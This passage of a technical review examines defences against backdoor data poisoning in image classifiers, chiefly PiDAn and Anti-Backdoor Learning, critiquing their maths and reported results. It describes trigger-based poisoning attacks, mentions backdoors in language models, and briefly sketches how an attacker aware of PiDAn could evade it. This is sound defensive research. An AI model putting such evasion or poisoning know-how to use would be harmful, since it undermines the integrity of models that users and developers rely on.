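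In this example, as in any number of dimensions, each weight is a sample's component along one direction, divided by √λ. If the defender computes P from the same scaled vectors, P contains the k strongest principal directions, and the weights use the next strongest. PiDAn is then closely related to spectral signatures, which score samples along the strongest direction.

Any cut-off on PiDAn's weights corresponds to a flat boundary between the scaled representations. A support vector machine that fits a flat boundary to the same vectors, with the correct answers to learn from, ought to do about as well as PiDAn, which found more than 95% of the poisoned images in Wang and colleagues' tests. Yet the support vector machine's accuracy was only 68% to 77%. One likely explanation is that it used the leading principal components, which PiDAn discards, as it did in another illustration in their paper.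 If so, the low accuracy shows that the groups overlap in the strongest directions, but not whether a flat boundary could separate them in other directions.

The example also works only because both poisoned samples are on the same side of the clean direction. If one of them were at −60 degrees instead, P would coincide with the clean direction, the clean samples would get a weight of 0, and the poisoned ones would get 0.71 and −0.71. Both poisoned weights would still be large in magnitude, but no single cut-off could separate them from the clean weights. Dividing the weights into two clusters would isolate one poisoned sample and group the other with the clean ones.

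PiDAn relies less on group means than SCAn does, but more than its subspace premise suggests. If two groups have the same mean after scaling, they also have the same average weight. The spread of their weights can still differ, and one of PiDAn's later steps can detect that difference, but the step that decides which samples to delete can make little use of it.

### How many directions to remove

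Wang and colleagues set k to the number of principal directions, taken strongest first, needed to reach 95% of the total variance. In the ten-sample example, the first direction holds only 86%, so the rule would keep both. P would then cover the whole plane, and every remainder would be zero, leaving nothing to score.

In a layer with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, there will usually be a remainder outside P, but it is always small. The squared lengths of the scaled samples add up to m, so in a class of 1,200 the squared lengths of the remainders add up to at most 60. Any direction along which the samples' squared components total more than 60 must lie at least partly in P.

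Suppose that 400 of the 1,200 samples are poisoned, and that they share one direction in which clean samples don't vary. If the poisoned samples make an angle φ with the clean subspace, that direction holds 400 sin²φ of the total. This amount exceeds 60 when φ is above about 23 degrees. When φ is 60 degrees, it is 300, a quarter of the total, and the direction would probably be among the first that the rule selects. The rule can therefore discard the clearest evidence of an attack when many samples are poisoned and all differ from clean ones in the same way. This is less of a risk when the poisoned samples differ from clean ones in many ways, because each direction then holds less and some are likely to remain.

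Having few poisoned samples causes the opposite problem. Ten samples of length 1 contribute at most 10 to any direction, so P may well leave their distinctive direction in place. But PiDAn scores samples along the strongest remaining direction. If ordinary variation among clean images contributes 15 to another remaining direction, PiDAn will use that one, and the weights will reflect a natural difference such as lighting.

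Wang and colleagues tried thresholds from 95% to 99% on traffic signs, and the infected class stood out almost equally at each. Its anomaly index, explained below, stayed between 34.5 and 37.5, where anything above 3 counts as infected. A higher threshold removes more directions, so each setting probably scored the samples along a different direction. The similar results suggest that the clean and poisoned groups differed in many directions, which is the favourable case. The test does not show what would happen with an attack whose effect is concentrated in one direction.

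### Why similar samples get similar weights

Wang and colleagues prove that samples with high coherence must have similar weights, and call this a grouping effect. The term comes from regression, where a model predicts a quantity from several variables and gives each one a coefficient. In *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, Zou and Hastie (2005) used it for methods that give nearly equal coefficients to strongly correlated variables.

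The proof takes a few lines. Let yᵢ = (I − PPᵀ)xᵢ be the remainder of sample i, and let Y be the matrix with these remainders as its columns. Removing P twice has the same effect as removing it once, so Xᵀ(I − PPᵀ)X = YᵀY. Since a is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, its i-th entry satisfies

λaᵢ = yᵢᵀYa

Subtracting the same equation for sample j and dividing by λ gives

aᵢ − aⱼ = (yᵢ − yⱼ)ᵀYa / λ

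The squared length of Ya is aᵀYᵀYa = λ, so its length is √λ. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, and therefore

|aᵢ − aⱼ| ≤ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ / √λ

Removing P cannot move two samples further apart, so ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖ is at most ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖. For two vectors of length 1, that distance is √(2(1 − ρᵢⱼ)). The result is

|aᵢ − aⱼ| ≤ √(2(1 − ρᵢⱼ)/λ)

Here λ is the top eigenvalue. Wang and colleagues state the result with λ as the square of that eigenvalue, but their proof uses the eigenvalue itself. The ten-sample example shows that the proof is right and the stated definition is wrong. A clean and a poisoned sample have a coherence of cos 60°, or 0.5, and their weights differ by 0.78. With λ = 1.39, the bound is 0.85, so it holds. With the square, 1.94, the bound would be 0.72, which is smaller than the actual difference.

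The bound is loose in practice. Wang and colleagues give values between 15 and 30 for λ in their two datasets. With λ = 20, the weights of two samples with a coherence of 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, can differ by up to √(0.02/20), or 0.032. In a class of 1,200 samples, the squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is 1/√1200, or 0.029. The bound therefore allows two nearly identical samples to differ by more than a typical weight. Limiting the difference to a tenth of a typical weight would require a coherence above 0.9999. If 20 is the square of the eigenvalue, as the stated definition implies, the correct bound is even looser, at 0.067.

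The 95% rule keeps the bound from getting much tighter. It limits λ to 5% of the number of samples, or 60 in this class. At that limit, two samples with a coherence of 0.99 could still differ by 63% of a typical weight. Centring also makes such high coherence rarer, because it removes what all clean members of the class share.

The bound limits how much two samples' weights can differ, so near-duplicates get similar weights. It does not show that clean and poisoned samples get different weights, because it would still hold if every sample in the class had the same weight.

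Earlier work on subspaces handled these two questions separately. In *Robust and Efficient Subspace Segmentation via Least Squares Regression*, Lu, Min and colleagues (2014) described each data point as a combination of the others and used the coefficients to sort the points into subspaces. They proved a grouping bound with the same √(2(1 − r)) term, where r is the correlation. They needed another theorem to show that points from different subspaces separate. It states that every coefficient linking such points is zero if the data is noise-free, there are enough samples, and the subspaces are independent, meaning that no subspace shares a non-zero vector with the others combined.

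PiDAn has a comparable guarantee only in the ideal case where P equals the clean subspace. Otherwise, the gap between the two groups' average weights depends on how far apart their means are along the scoring direction, which has to be measured. Users can also tighten the bounds from Zou and Hastie and from Lu and colleagues by increasing a penalty they set themselves, whereas in PiDAn the data determine λ.

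### From weights to a cleaned dataset

Every class now has a list of weights, whether or not it contains poison. In a clean class, Wang and colleagues expect the weights to form a single hump that resembles a Gaussian distribution. In an infected class, they expect two humps. For each class t, PiDAn therefore fits one Gaussian to the weights, then a mixture of two, and calculates

Jₜ = −2 log(L₀/L₁)

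where L₀ is the likelihood of the weights under one Gaussian and L₁ their likelihood under two. A large Jₜ means that two Gaussians fit much better. To fit the mixture, PiDAn uses the expectation–maximisation algorithm, which alternates between estimating how likely each weight is to belong to each Gaussian and refitting the Gaussians accordingly.

Tang and colleagues' SCAn makes the same comparison on full representation vectors, which requires estimating a covariance matrix with hundreds or thousands of rows. PiDAn has only one number per sample at this stage. Its two Gaussians, unlike SCAn's, can have different widths, so this step can detect two groups with the same average weight but different spreads.

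Wang and colleagues state that Jₜ follows a chi-square distribution, with as many degrees of freedom as the second model has extra parameters. This standard result holds for many pairs of models but fails for mixtures. *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) gives one reason, which is that the likelihood of a Gaussian mixture grows without limit if one Gaussian is centred on a single data point and its width shrinks towards zero. Chen, Li and Liu (2018), in *Homogeneity testing under finite location-scale mixtures*, trace the recognition of such problems to work from 1985. Both papers use a modified test. For a mixture of two Gaussians with different widths, its statistic approaches a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, whereas counting the extra parameters would give three.

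The mistake does little damage, because PiDAn never compares Jₜ with a chi-square table. It compares the classes with each other, by means of an anomaly index:

Ĵₜ = |Jₜ − median(J)| / (c · APD(J))

APD is a measure of spread based on the absolute differences between pairs of classes, and c = 1.1926 is a correction factor. Like the median, APD is hardly affected by a few extreme values, so one infected class with a huge Jₜ doesn't inflate the spread much and still stands out. PiDAn reports a class as infected if its Jₜ is above the median and its index exceeds a threshold. If the median were 50 and the corrected spread 20, a class would need a Jₜ above 110 to pass a threshold of 3.

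Wang and colleagues try thresholds of 2, 2.5 and 3 and treat them as confidence levels from 97.7% to 99.9%. These percentages come from the normal distribution, although they note that Jₜ is not symmetrically distributed. In their experiments, between 1.6% and 5.5% of clean classes exceeded the threshold of 3, so 99.9% overstates how often the test is right about a clean class.

The index also needs a fair number of classes, most of them clean. With only two classes, both are equally far from the median, so the index cannot flag either as an outlier. For two-class models, Wang and colleagues compare the values of Jₜ directly.

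Once PiDAn has identified an infected class, it runs k-means on the weights to split the samples in two. Because each sample has a single weight, this amounts to setting a cut-off halfway between the two cluster averages. PiDAn does not use the mixture fitted in the previous step for this split, although that mixture already estimates how likely each sample is to belong to each group and allows for groups of different widths.

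The defender then deletes the smaller cluster and retrains the network from scratch on the remaining data. Alternatively, the defender can relabel the samples in that cluster with their source class and continue training, as in activation clustering. This requires knowing the source class, which the defender can't determine from PiDAn's weights.

K-means splits clean classes too, so a false alarm in the detection step can make the defender discard up to half of a clean class. A more serious error is possible if poisoned samples outnumber clean ones in the target class. The strongest principal directions may then describe the poisoned samples. Even if the weights separate the two groups perfectly, the clean samples form the smaller cluster, so PiDAn would delete them and retrain the network on the poisoned ones.

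## What PiDAn's experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested PiDAn on two image classifiers. The first was AlexNet, a network from 2012, which they trained on 20 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, with 800 clean images per class. They picked ten random pairs of source and target classes and added 400 poisoned images to the target class of each pair. The second was a small eight-layer network for the 43 classes of GTSRB. For this network they chose three pairs where a mistake could cause an accident: a stop sign classified as a speed limit of 60, a limit of 30 as a limit of 80, and a no-entry sign as a yield sign. They added 800 poisoned images for each pair.

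Poisoned images make up a large share of the target classes, even though the overall poisoning rates are only 2.4% on ImageNet and 2.2% on GTSRB. The ImageNet target classes have 50 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones, four times as many as Saha and colleagues used in their two-class tests. An average GTSRB class has about 820 clean images, so adding 800 poisoned ones would nearly double it, although class sizes vary widely. These conditions favour PiDAn, which becomes less reliable when there is less poison.

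For each pair, Wang and colleagues ran the BadNets, TaCT and hidden trigger attacks, using small coloured squares as triggers. The hidden trigger attack was the weakest, with success rates of 78.2% on ImageNet and 84.1% on GTSRB. The other two reached about 90% on ImageNet and 96% on GTSRB. None of the attacks lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.8 percentage points.

### Finding the infected class

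The table compares PiDAn, at its strictest threshold of 3, with two older methods. Each cell gives the share of infected classes that the method flagged, followed by the share of clean classes that it flagged by mistake.

| Dataset and attack | PiDAn | SCAn | Activation clustering (silhouette above 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hidden trigger | 88.0% / 2.1% | 83.0% / 6.8% | 50.0% / 39.5% |
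| ImageNet, TaCT | 98.0% / 2.1% | 96.0% / 5.3% | 50.0% / 38.4% |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 100% / 1.6% | 100% / 4.2% | 51.0% / 38.4% |
| GTSRB, hidden trigger | 96.7% / 5.2% | 96.7% / 5.9% | 76.6% / 60.2% |
| GTSRB, TaCT | 96.7% / 5.5% | 96.7% / 4.8% | 100% / 62.4% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 100% / 4.0% | 100% / 5.2% | 100% / 59.5% |

PiDAn does better than SCAn on ImageNet, but the two are about equal on GTSRB. The GTSRB detection rates are consistent with 30 trials per attack, probably ten for each pair of signs, so 96.7% would mean one miss. The hidden trigger attack on ImageNet is the hardest case for PiDAn. Lowering the threshold to 2 raises detection of this attack only from 88% to 92%, while false positives rise from 2.1% to 13.2%.

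Even the low false positive rates matter when there are many classes. A GTSRB model with one infected class has 42 clean ones, and at a rate of 4.0% to 5.5%, PiDAn would typically flag about two of them along with the infected class. If the rate is similar in models without a backdoor, PiDAn would also flag about two classes in a clean GTSRB model, so a flagged class would be weak evidence of an attack.

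This comparison may understate how well the older methods work. Wang and colleagues judged activation clustering by its silhouette score alone, and clean and infected classes both scored between about 0.08 and 0.14. They did not use the more reliable test of retraining without one cluster. SCAn also did much worse than in its inventors' own tests. Against TaCT on GTSRB, it flagged 4.8% of clean classes, compared with the 0.15% that Tang and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the amount of poison or from how each team set SCAn up.

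### Finding the poisoned images

PiDAn has a clearer advantage in the next step, which separates poisoned from clean images within an infected class. The ranges below cover the three attacks.

| Method | ImageNet: detection rate | ImageNet: false positive rate | GTSRB: detection rate | GTSRB: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PiDAn | 95.2–96.5% | 3.0–4.4% | 97.5–98.5% | 11.9–13.4% |
| Activation clustering | 74.6–80.3% | 7.4–11.5% | 71.4–82.9% | 12.6–16.5% |
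| SCAn | 64.8–65.8% | 32.6–34.5% | 33.1–35.0% | 51.5–52.2% |

In an ImageNet target class, PiDAn would remove 381 to 386 of the 400 poisoned images, along with 24 to 35 of the 800 clean ones. On GTSRB, it would remove a larger share of the clean images, more than 10% in every reported result, although Wang and colleagues conclude that PiDAn misidentifies less than 10% of clean samples.

On GTSRB, SCAn flagged nearly every infected class, but then marked a larger share of the clean images than of the poisoned ones. Swapping its two groups would not help much, since it would then catch about two thirds of the poisoned images but also flag nearly half of the clean ones. SCAn may have split each class by some natural difference between the photographs, such as lighting.

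PiDAn is also much faster. On a desktop processor, it took 124 seconds to compute the weights for ImageNet and 6 seconds for GTSRB. SCAn took 11.2 hours for ImageNet and 550 seconds for GTSRB. ImageNet takes longer despite having fewer images because AlexNet produces 4,096 features per image, while the GTSRB network produces only 512. PiDAn's times cover only the weights, and both methods first require a network trained on the suspect data.

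### Retraining on the cleaned data

Wang and colleagues then removed the images that PiDAn had identified and retrained the networks. They did the same with spectral signatures. The table shows the attack success rate for each pair.

| Pair | Before | After PiDAn | After spectral signatures | Poisoned images removed by spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet 1 | 93.1% | 7.7% | 96.6% | 0 of 400 |
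| ImageNet 2 | 70.8% | 0.0% | 70.0% | 100 |
| ImageNet 3 | 82.3% | 2.3% | 73.9% | 87 |
| ImageNet 4 | 78.5% | 0.8% | 68.6% | 126 |
| ImageNet 5 | 89.2% | 12.3% | 86.9% | 74 |
| ImageNet 6 | 73.3% | 2.5% | 71.7% | 72 |
| ImageNet 7 | 86.8% | 8.8% | 67.7% | 157 |
| ImageNet 8 | 73.9% | 4.6% | 54.6% | 163 |
| ImageNet 9 | 91.1% | 3.7% | 93.1% | 56 |
| ImageNet 10 | 86.2% | 6.1% | 83.1% | 174 |
| GTSRB 1 | 97.4% | 5.1% | 93.6% | 105 of 800 |
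| GTSRB 2 | 70.7% | 13.2% | 76.9% | 23 |
| GTSRB 3 | 97.1% | 7.9% | 75.7% | 215 |

PiDAn greatly weakened every backdoor, and the error on ordinary images rose by at most half a percentage point. In two of the 13 pairs, more than 10% of triggered source images still reach the target class, although Wang and colleagues say the rate is below 10%. The higher rate is 13.2%, for the pair in which a speed limit of 30 is misread as 80, but their text gives 9.5% for this pair. Some of the remaining errors may be ordinary mistakes, since the two signs look similar.

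The comparison with spectral signatures is unfair. Wang and colleagues used the method to remove the 15% of samples with the highest scores, following Tran and colleagues. But Tran and colleagues remove 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned samples, which comes to 15% only when about 10% of the class is poisoned. With 400 poisoned images in a class of 1,200, Tran and colleagues' rule would remove 600 images, but the 15% quota removes only 180. Even a perfect ranking would therefore have left 220 poisoned images in the training set.

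The counts in the table suggest that spectral signatures sometimes ranked the images very well. For pair 10, 174 of the 180 removed images would have been poisoned, and for pairs 7 and 8 about nine in ten. Random removal would have caught about 60 poisoned images. Pairs 5, 6 and 9 were close to 60, and pair 1 had no poisoned images removed. Spectral signatures therefore failed on some pairs, but a larger removal quota might have improved the results on others.

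### Clean samples, source classes and triggers

Wang and colleagues varied the number of clean images that PiDAn uses for centring, expressed as a share of the clean training images in the target class.

| Clean images, as a share of the class | ImageNet, TaCT | ImageNet, BadNets | GTSRB, TaCT | GTSRB, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 65% | 63% | 80.0% | 86.7% |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
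| 4% | 90% | 93% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 98% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% |

The figures are the share of infected classes detected at a threshold of 3. PiDAn does surprisingly well with only 0.2% trusted images, which is one or two per ImageNet class. Detection on ImageNet still rises by 16 to 19 points between 1% and 10%, so Wang and colleagues' claim that performance does not change significantly above 1% is fair for GTSRB but not for ImageNet. The main ImageNet results for these two attacks, 98% and 100%, match the 10% row, which requires 80 trusted images per class. Since the defender doesn't know which class is infected, all 20 classes need them, or 1,600 images in total.

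The other variations mattered less. Wang and colleagues took poisoned images from 2 to 10 source classes on ImageNet and from 2 to 42 on GTSRB, where 42 is every class except the target. The anomaly index of the infected class stayed above 3 throughout. PiDAn can therefore flag a class whose poison comes from many source classes, but this result doesn't establish that k-means can still pick out the poisoned images. That could be harder because images from 42 classes need not lie near a common subspace.

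On GTSRB, the index ranged from 10.0 to 14.6 for triggers between 3×3 and 7×7 pixels, with no clear trend, and from 10.4 to 17.9 when the trigger's position varied. The index also exceeded the threshold for two triggers that covered the whole image. In the GTSRB test of how many directions to remove, the index was about 35, so it seems to depend more on the particular model than on the trigger's size or position.

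Wang and colleagues also trained two-class models on each of the 13 pairs and compared the likelihood ratio Jₜ of the two classes. The ratio was between 26 and 119 for the clean classes and between 360 and 1,104 for the infected ones, and in every pair the infected class scored at least 4.5 times as high as the clean one. But one of two classes will always score higher, even if both are clean, so a defender would need a fixed cut-off to tell whether a model has a backdoor.

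The same numbers are inconsistent with the claim that Jₜ follows a chi-square distribution in clean classes. With three degrees of freedom, a value above 26 should occur less than once in 100,000 cases, yet all 13 clean classes exceeded it. The weights of a clean class are evidently not Gaussian. PiDAn can still work because infected classes depart from a single Gaussian much further than clean ones.

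### An attack that hides its representations

One experiment tested PiDAn against adversarial embedding, an attack that tries to remove the difference PiDAn relies on. The attacker, who must control training, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell poisoned representations from clean ones. The attacker also adds a term to the classifier's loss that gets smaller as the discriminator does worse. A weight, λ, sets how much this term counts relative to ordinary classification.

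Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training samples and raised λ step by step. As λ grew, the anomaly index of the infected class fell but stayed above 3, and the model's accuracy dropped heavily. They give a figure of "around 20%" for λ of 40 and 50, which could mean either the accuracy lost or the accuracy left. Either way, an owner who tested the model on ordinary images would probably notice the drop.

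This result is encouraging for PiDAn, but the attack was a general one that aimed to fool a discriminator, not to lower PiDAn's weights or make their distribution look like it has a single peak. An attacker who knew the algorithm could penalise the part of each poisoned representation that lies outside the leading principal directions, which is the only part PiDAn uses. The attack also used more than twice the poisoning rate of the main experiments, and a stealthier attacker would use a lower rate.

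### How far the results carry

Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the defences they surveyed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark of 1,000 classes. Wang and colleagues' tests were better than many in some respects, because they used photographs from ImageNet, included an attack whose poisoned images carry correct labels, and reported running times, which few papers do.

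Still, 20 classes with 800 images each make a much smaller dataset than the full benchmark, and both networks are small by current standards. In over 3,000 experiments with other defences, Abad and colleagues found that good results on easy datasets did not carry over to realistic ones. PiDAn may be especially sensitive to such changes because it depends on the geometry of one layer. Its experiments also include no residual networks or transformers, newer architectures that could arrange clean and poisoned samples differently.

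The survey cannot settle the matter because it does not include PiDAn. It covers only papers from nine leading conferences and two popular older defences. The method also seems to have been renamed. NYU Abu Dhabi's *Publications & Patents* lists a March 2024 journal article by the same six authors, which describes the method as a "subspace projective clustering approach" and is probably the published version of PiDAn. No independent replication or comparison appears to exist under either name.

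## Isolating samples that are learned too fast

PiDAn and the other methods covered so far examine a network's representations after training. A defender who controls training can also record how quickly the network learns each sample. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, found that networks learned poisoned samples much faster than clean ones. Their defence, ABL, isolates a small group of samples that the network learned unusually quickly, then trains the network to unlearn them.

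### Why triggers are easy to learn

Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and trained a small residual network, in which some connections skip layers. For all nine, the average loss on poisoned samples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs. It fell faster for stronger attacks and, in a test with BadNets, at higher poisoning rates.

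A network that learns to recognise cats must handle many poses, colours and backgrounds. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image and always has the same label, so a few neurons are enough to detect it. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* tested this by giving a network a second path of only two layers from the input to the classifier, and averaging the predictions of the two paths. Early in training, the shallow path had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deep one. After one epoch, it had gathered most poisoned images in a tight cluster, while the deep path scattered them, often near their true classes.

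*BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, offers a gradient-based explanation for why models learn poisoned samples quickly. A sample's gradient gives the direction and size of the weight change that would reduce its loss fastest. In its tests, poisoned samples had larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients pointed in more similar directions, especially in early epochs. Because of this similarity, the gradients add up rather than largely cancelling out as unrelated ones would.

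Suppose that every gradient has length 1, that all poisoned gradients point the same way, and that clean ones point in random directions. With 5,000 poisoned samples in 50,000, the sum of the poisoned gradients has length 5,000, and the sum of the 45,000 clean ones has length about √45,000, or 212. With only 50 poisoned samples, the lengths are 50 and about 223. Real clean gradients aren't random, because images of the same class share features, but *BackdoorBench* describes a similar effect at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, where the poisoned gradients were still large and well aligned but too few to dominate training.

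Backdoors in language models can also be easy to learn. Networks tend to fit smooth functions before more complex ones. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) found that the mapping from trigger to target label is smoother than the mapping for the ordinary task, and that models learn it sooner.

### Widening the gap

Li and colleagues argue that deleting the samples with the lowest loss after about five epochs doesn't work. The loss curves show averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss at that point. Those left behind could be enough for a backdoor, since certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images. If the defender waits longer, many clean samples will have a low loss too. ABL therefore first increases the difference in loss between poisoned and clean samples.

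For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the usual loss with one that Li and colleagues call local gradient ascent:

L = average over all samples of sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

Here ℓ is the sample's ordinary loss, γ is a threshold set to 0.5, and the sign is +1 when the loss is above the threshold and −1 when it is below. Training lowers a sample's loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but raises it if it falls below 0.5. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the sample's label a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%. The losses of clean samples tend to stay near 0.5, while those of poisoned samples drop well below it.

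The formula treats clean and poisoned samples alike, so it pushes the loss of poisoned samples back up as well. Li and colleagues say that poisoned samples escape the constraint because their loss falls so quickly, but don't analyse this further. Their measurements support the claim, at least for BadNets. The table shows how many samples in the 1% with the lowest loss after 20 epochs were poisoned, for datasets with a 10% poisoning rate.

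| Dataset | Ordinary training | Local gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 89% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset (12 classes) | 21% | 100% |

Thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave the same result as 0.5, although 1.5 made training less stable. Flooding, an existing technique against overfitting, worked almost as well. Its loss is |ℓ − b| + b, where b is a chosen level. Both formulas have the same gradient when applied to each sample separately, so the similar results are unsurprising.

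Li and colleagues also used activation clustering and spectral signatures to select 1% of the samples. Both methods did well against BadNets and another attack with a fixed trigger, but poorly against four attacks whose triggers cover the whole image or are otherwise complex. ABL had the highest precision against each of the six attacks.

### Unlearning the backdoor from a tenth of the poison

After epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images in CIFAR-10. If the poisoning rate is 10%, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the rest of the data. ABL then trains with a second loss:

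L = (average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples)

Minimising this loss makes the network better at the remaining samples and worse at the isolated ones. According to the paper's main text, ABL uses this loss from epoch 20 to epoch 100. According to its appendix, however, the network first trained normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to recover its accuracy, and unlearning took only the last 20 epochs, at a much lower learning rate. The network therefore had plenty of time to learn the backdoor before ABL removed it.

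Unlearning the 500 isolated images can remove the backdoor even though 4,500 poisoned images remain in the data. Those 4,500 images have the same trigger and target label, so weakening the link between trigger and label for the isolated images weakens it for all of them. The formula also gives the isolated images much more weight, because it averages the two groups separately. If all 500 isolated images are poisoned, their total weight is 1. The other 4,500 are among 49,500 remaining images and have a total weight of 4,500/49,500, or about 0.09, so the pressure to unlearn the trigger is about 11 times as strong as the pressure to keep it.

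Other ways of using the isolated samples were much less effective. Li and colleagues compared ten alternatives against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, using ABL to isolate either 20% or 1% of the data. The table gives the attack success rate for some of them, which was 100% without a defence.

| What the defender does | 20% isolated | 1% isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune all layers on the remaining data | 99.1% | 100% |
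| Add noise to the isolated images | 57.5% | 100% |
| Shuffle the labels of the isolated images | 30.2% | 100% |
| Relabel the isolated images with a network trained on the rest | 21.3% | 100% |
| Retrain from scratch on the remaining data | 11.2% | 100% |
| ABL | 3.0% | 3.0% |

ABL's figures are identical in both columns and match its standard result with 1% isolated, so Li and colleagues probably did not run it at 20%. In a separate test, isolating more samples reduced attack success further but also lowered clean accuracy.

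Retraining fails with 1% isolated because the poison left in the data plants the backdoor again. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) found the same problem with much less poison. With 1% of the training data poisoned, retraining failed even after 80% of the poisoned samples were removed, which on CIFAR-10 would leave 100 poisoned images. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the weights most important to the identified samples, removed a BadNets backdoor with only 10% of the poison identified, but it noticeably reduced accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf, 2024) introduced a version that cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Unlearning can therefore succeed with a list of poisoned samples that is too incomplete for retraining to work.

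### Results against ten attacks

Li and colleagues tested ABL on CIFAR-10 against the nine earlier attacks and the composite attack, all at a poisoning rate of 10%. They compared ABL with Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which repairs a trained network with a small set of clean images.

| Attack | Trigger | Attack success after ABL | Attack success after NAD | Clean accuracy after ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
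| BadNets | Fixed patch | 3.0% | 3.6% | 86.1% |
| Trojan | Watermark derived from a network | 3.8% | 18.2% | 87.5% |
| Blend | Faint overlay | 16.2% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| Dynamic | Different pattern in each image | 18.5% | 22.5% | 85.3% |
| SIG | Faint stripes, correct labels | 0.1% | 1.9% | 88.3% |
| CL | Patch and noise, correct labels | 0.0% | 16.1% | 89.0% |
| Feature collision | Optimised changes, correct labels | 0.1% | 58.7% | 82.4% |
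| DFST | Change of image style | 5.3% | 35.2% | 79.8% |
| Latent backdoor | Optimised pattern | 0.1% | 10.2% | 80.5% |
| Composite | Mixture of ordinary image features | 29.8% | 33.1% | 84.7% |
| Average | | 7.7% | 20.4% | 84.8% |

Without a defence, the average attack success rate was 97.7%. ABL reduced the averages on GTSRB and the ImageNet subset from over 99% to 7.3% and 6.0%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 1%, where ABL isolates as many images as were poisoned, the success rates of six attacks were between 0% and 13.4%. Isolating a fixed 1% of the images is less suitable when an attacker poisons only a few dozen.

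On CIFAR-10, the defence is weakest against Blend, Dynamic and the composite attack. Blend still succeeded 24.6% of the time on GTSRB and 21.4% on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suggest that Blend and SIG are harder to isolate because their triggers mix with the background and resemble patterns in clean images. That explanation doesn't fit their results for SIG, whose success rate fell to 0.1% on CIFAR-10.

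The clean accuracy of 84.8% is slightly higher than the 83.6% average for undefended networks trained on the same poisoned data. But Li and colleagues used random crops, flips and masking in the defences but not in the attacks, which may explain the improvement. An undefended network trained on clean data reached 89.1%, so their claim that ABL matches training on clean data is too strong.

They then increased the amount of poison while still isolating only 1% of the data. The table shows attack success after ABL.

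| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.8% | 16.2% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 16.1% | 27.3% | 25.7% |
| 70% | 5.0% | 29.3% | 62.3% | 69.4% |

The weights in the second loss help explain the decline. With 50% of the data poisoned, the pressure to unlearn the backdoor is only about twice as strong as the pressure to keep it, and with 70% poisoned, it is 1.4 times as strong. BadNets is an exception, perhaps because its trigger is simple. Li and colleagues reasonably point out that nobody should train on a dataset that is 70% poisoned.

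ABL always isolates 1% of the samples and unlearns them, so it can reduce accuracy even when the data is clean. On clean CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues measured a drop from 89.1% to 88.4%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports much larger drops, from 91.2% to 70.4% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 99.3% to 83.9% on clean GTSRB. The two papers used similar small networks on CIFAR-10, so the setup of ABL probably matters a great deal. However, the later paper's accuracy and attack success rate for ABL against BadNets match the original's to two decimal places and were probably copied, so it is not a fully independent check of ABL.

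### Poisoned samples that are not learned first

*BackdoorBench* compared how fast models learn poisoned and clean samples on CIFAR-10, using the BadNets, Blend and SIG attacks. In most cases the loss fell much faster on poisoned samples, especially with more poisoned data or a stronger trigger. But with BadNets it sometimes fell more slowly, even though the attack eventually had a high success rate. *BackdoorBench* attributes this to augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of images during training, which the small BadNets patch doesn't reliably survive. ABL avoids this problem by not using augmentation in its first 20 epochs, but a defender who only records losses during ordinary training may still encounter it.

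Clean-label attacks can also prevent isolation. *BackdoorBench* ran ABL against the label-consistent attack, which is closely related to CL in the table above. All 500 isolated images were poisoned at a poisoning rate of 10%, but none were at 5%. Clean-label poison has to come from the target class, which makes up exactly 10% of CIFAR-10. If the benchmark measured the rate against the whole training set, every image of that class had a trigger in the 10% test. Li and colleagues also list a rate of 10% for SIG and CL, so the same may apply to their results of almost 0%.

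In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail how training differs between attacks. They measured the mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the input and the last hidden layer's representation, and between that representation and the network's prediction. They added noise to the activations because the first measurement would stay constant throughout training in a network without randomness. Most of their tests used the residual network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a poisoning rate of 10% for attacks with wrong labels and 25% of the target class for the label-consistent attack.

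Their visualisations of the representations show clear differences in timing:

- **BadNets:** Poisoned samples formed a separate cluster early on. It later divided into smaller clusters as the network also learned what the original images showed.
- **Blend:** Poisoned samples quickly formed a compact cluster, and the network discarded nearly all other information about them.
- **WaNet:** Poisoned samples stayed mixed with clean ones at first and separated only later in training.
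- **Label-consistent:** Poisoned samples started out scattered among several classes and gradually merged into the target class.

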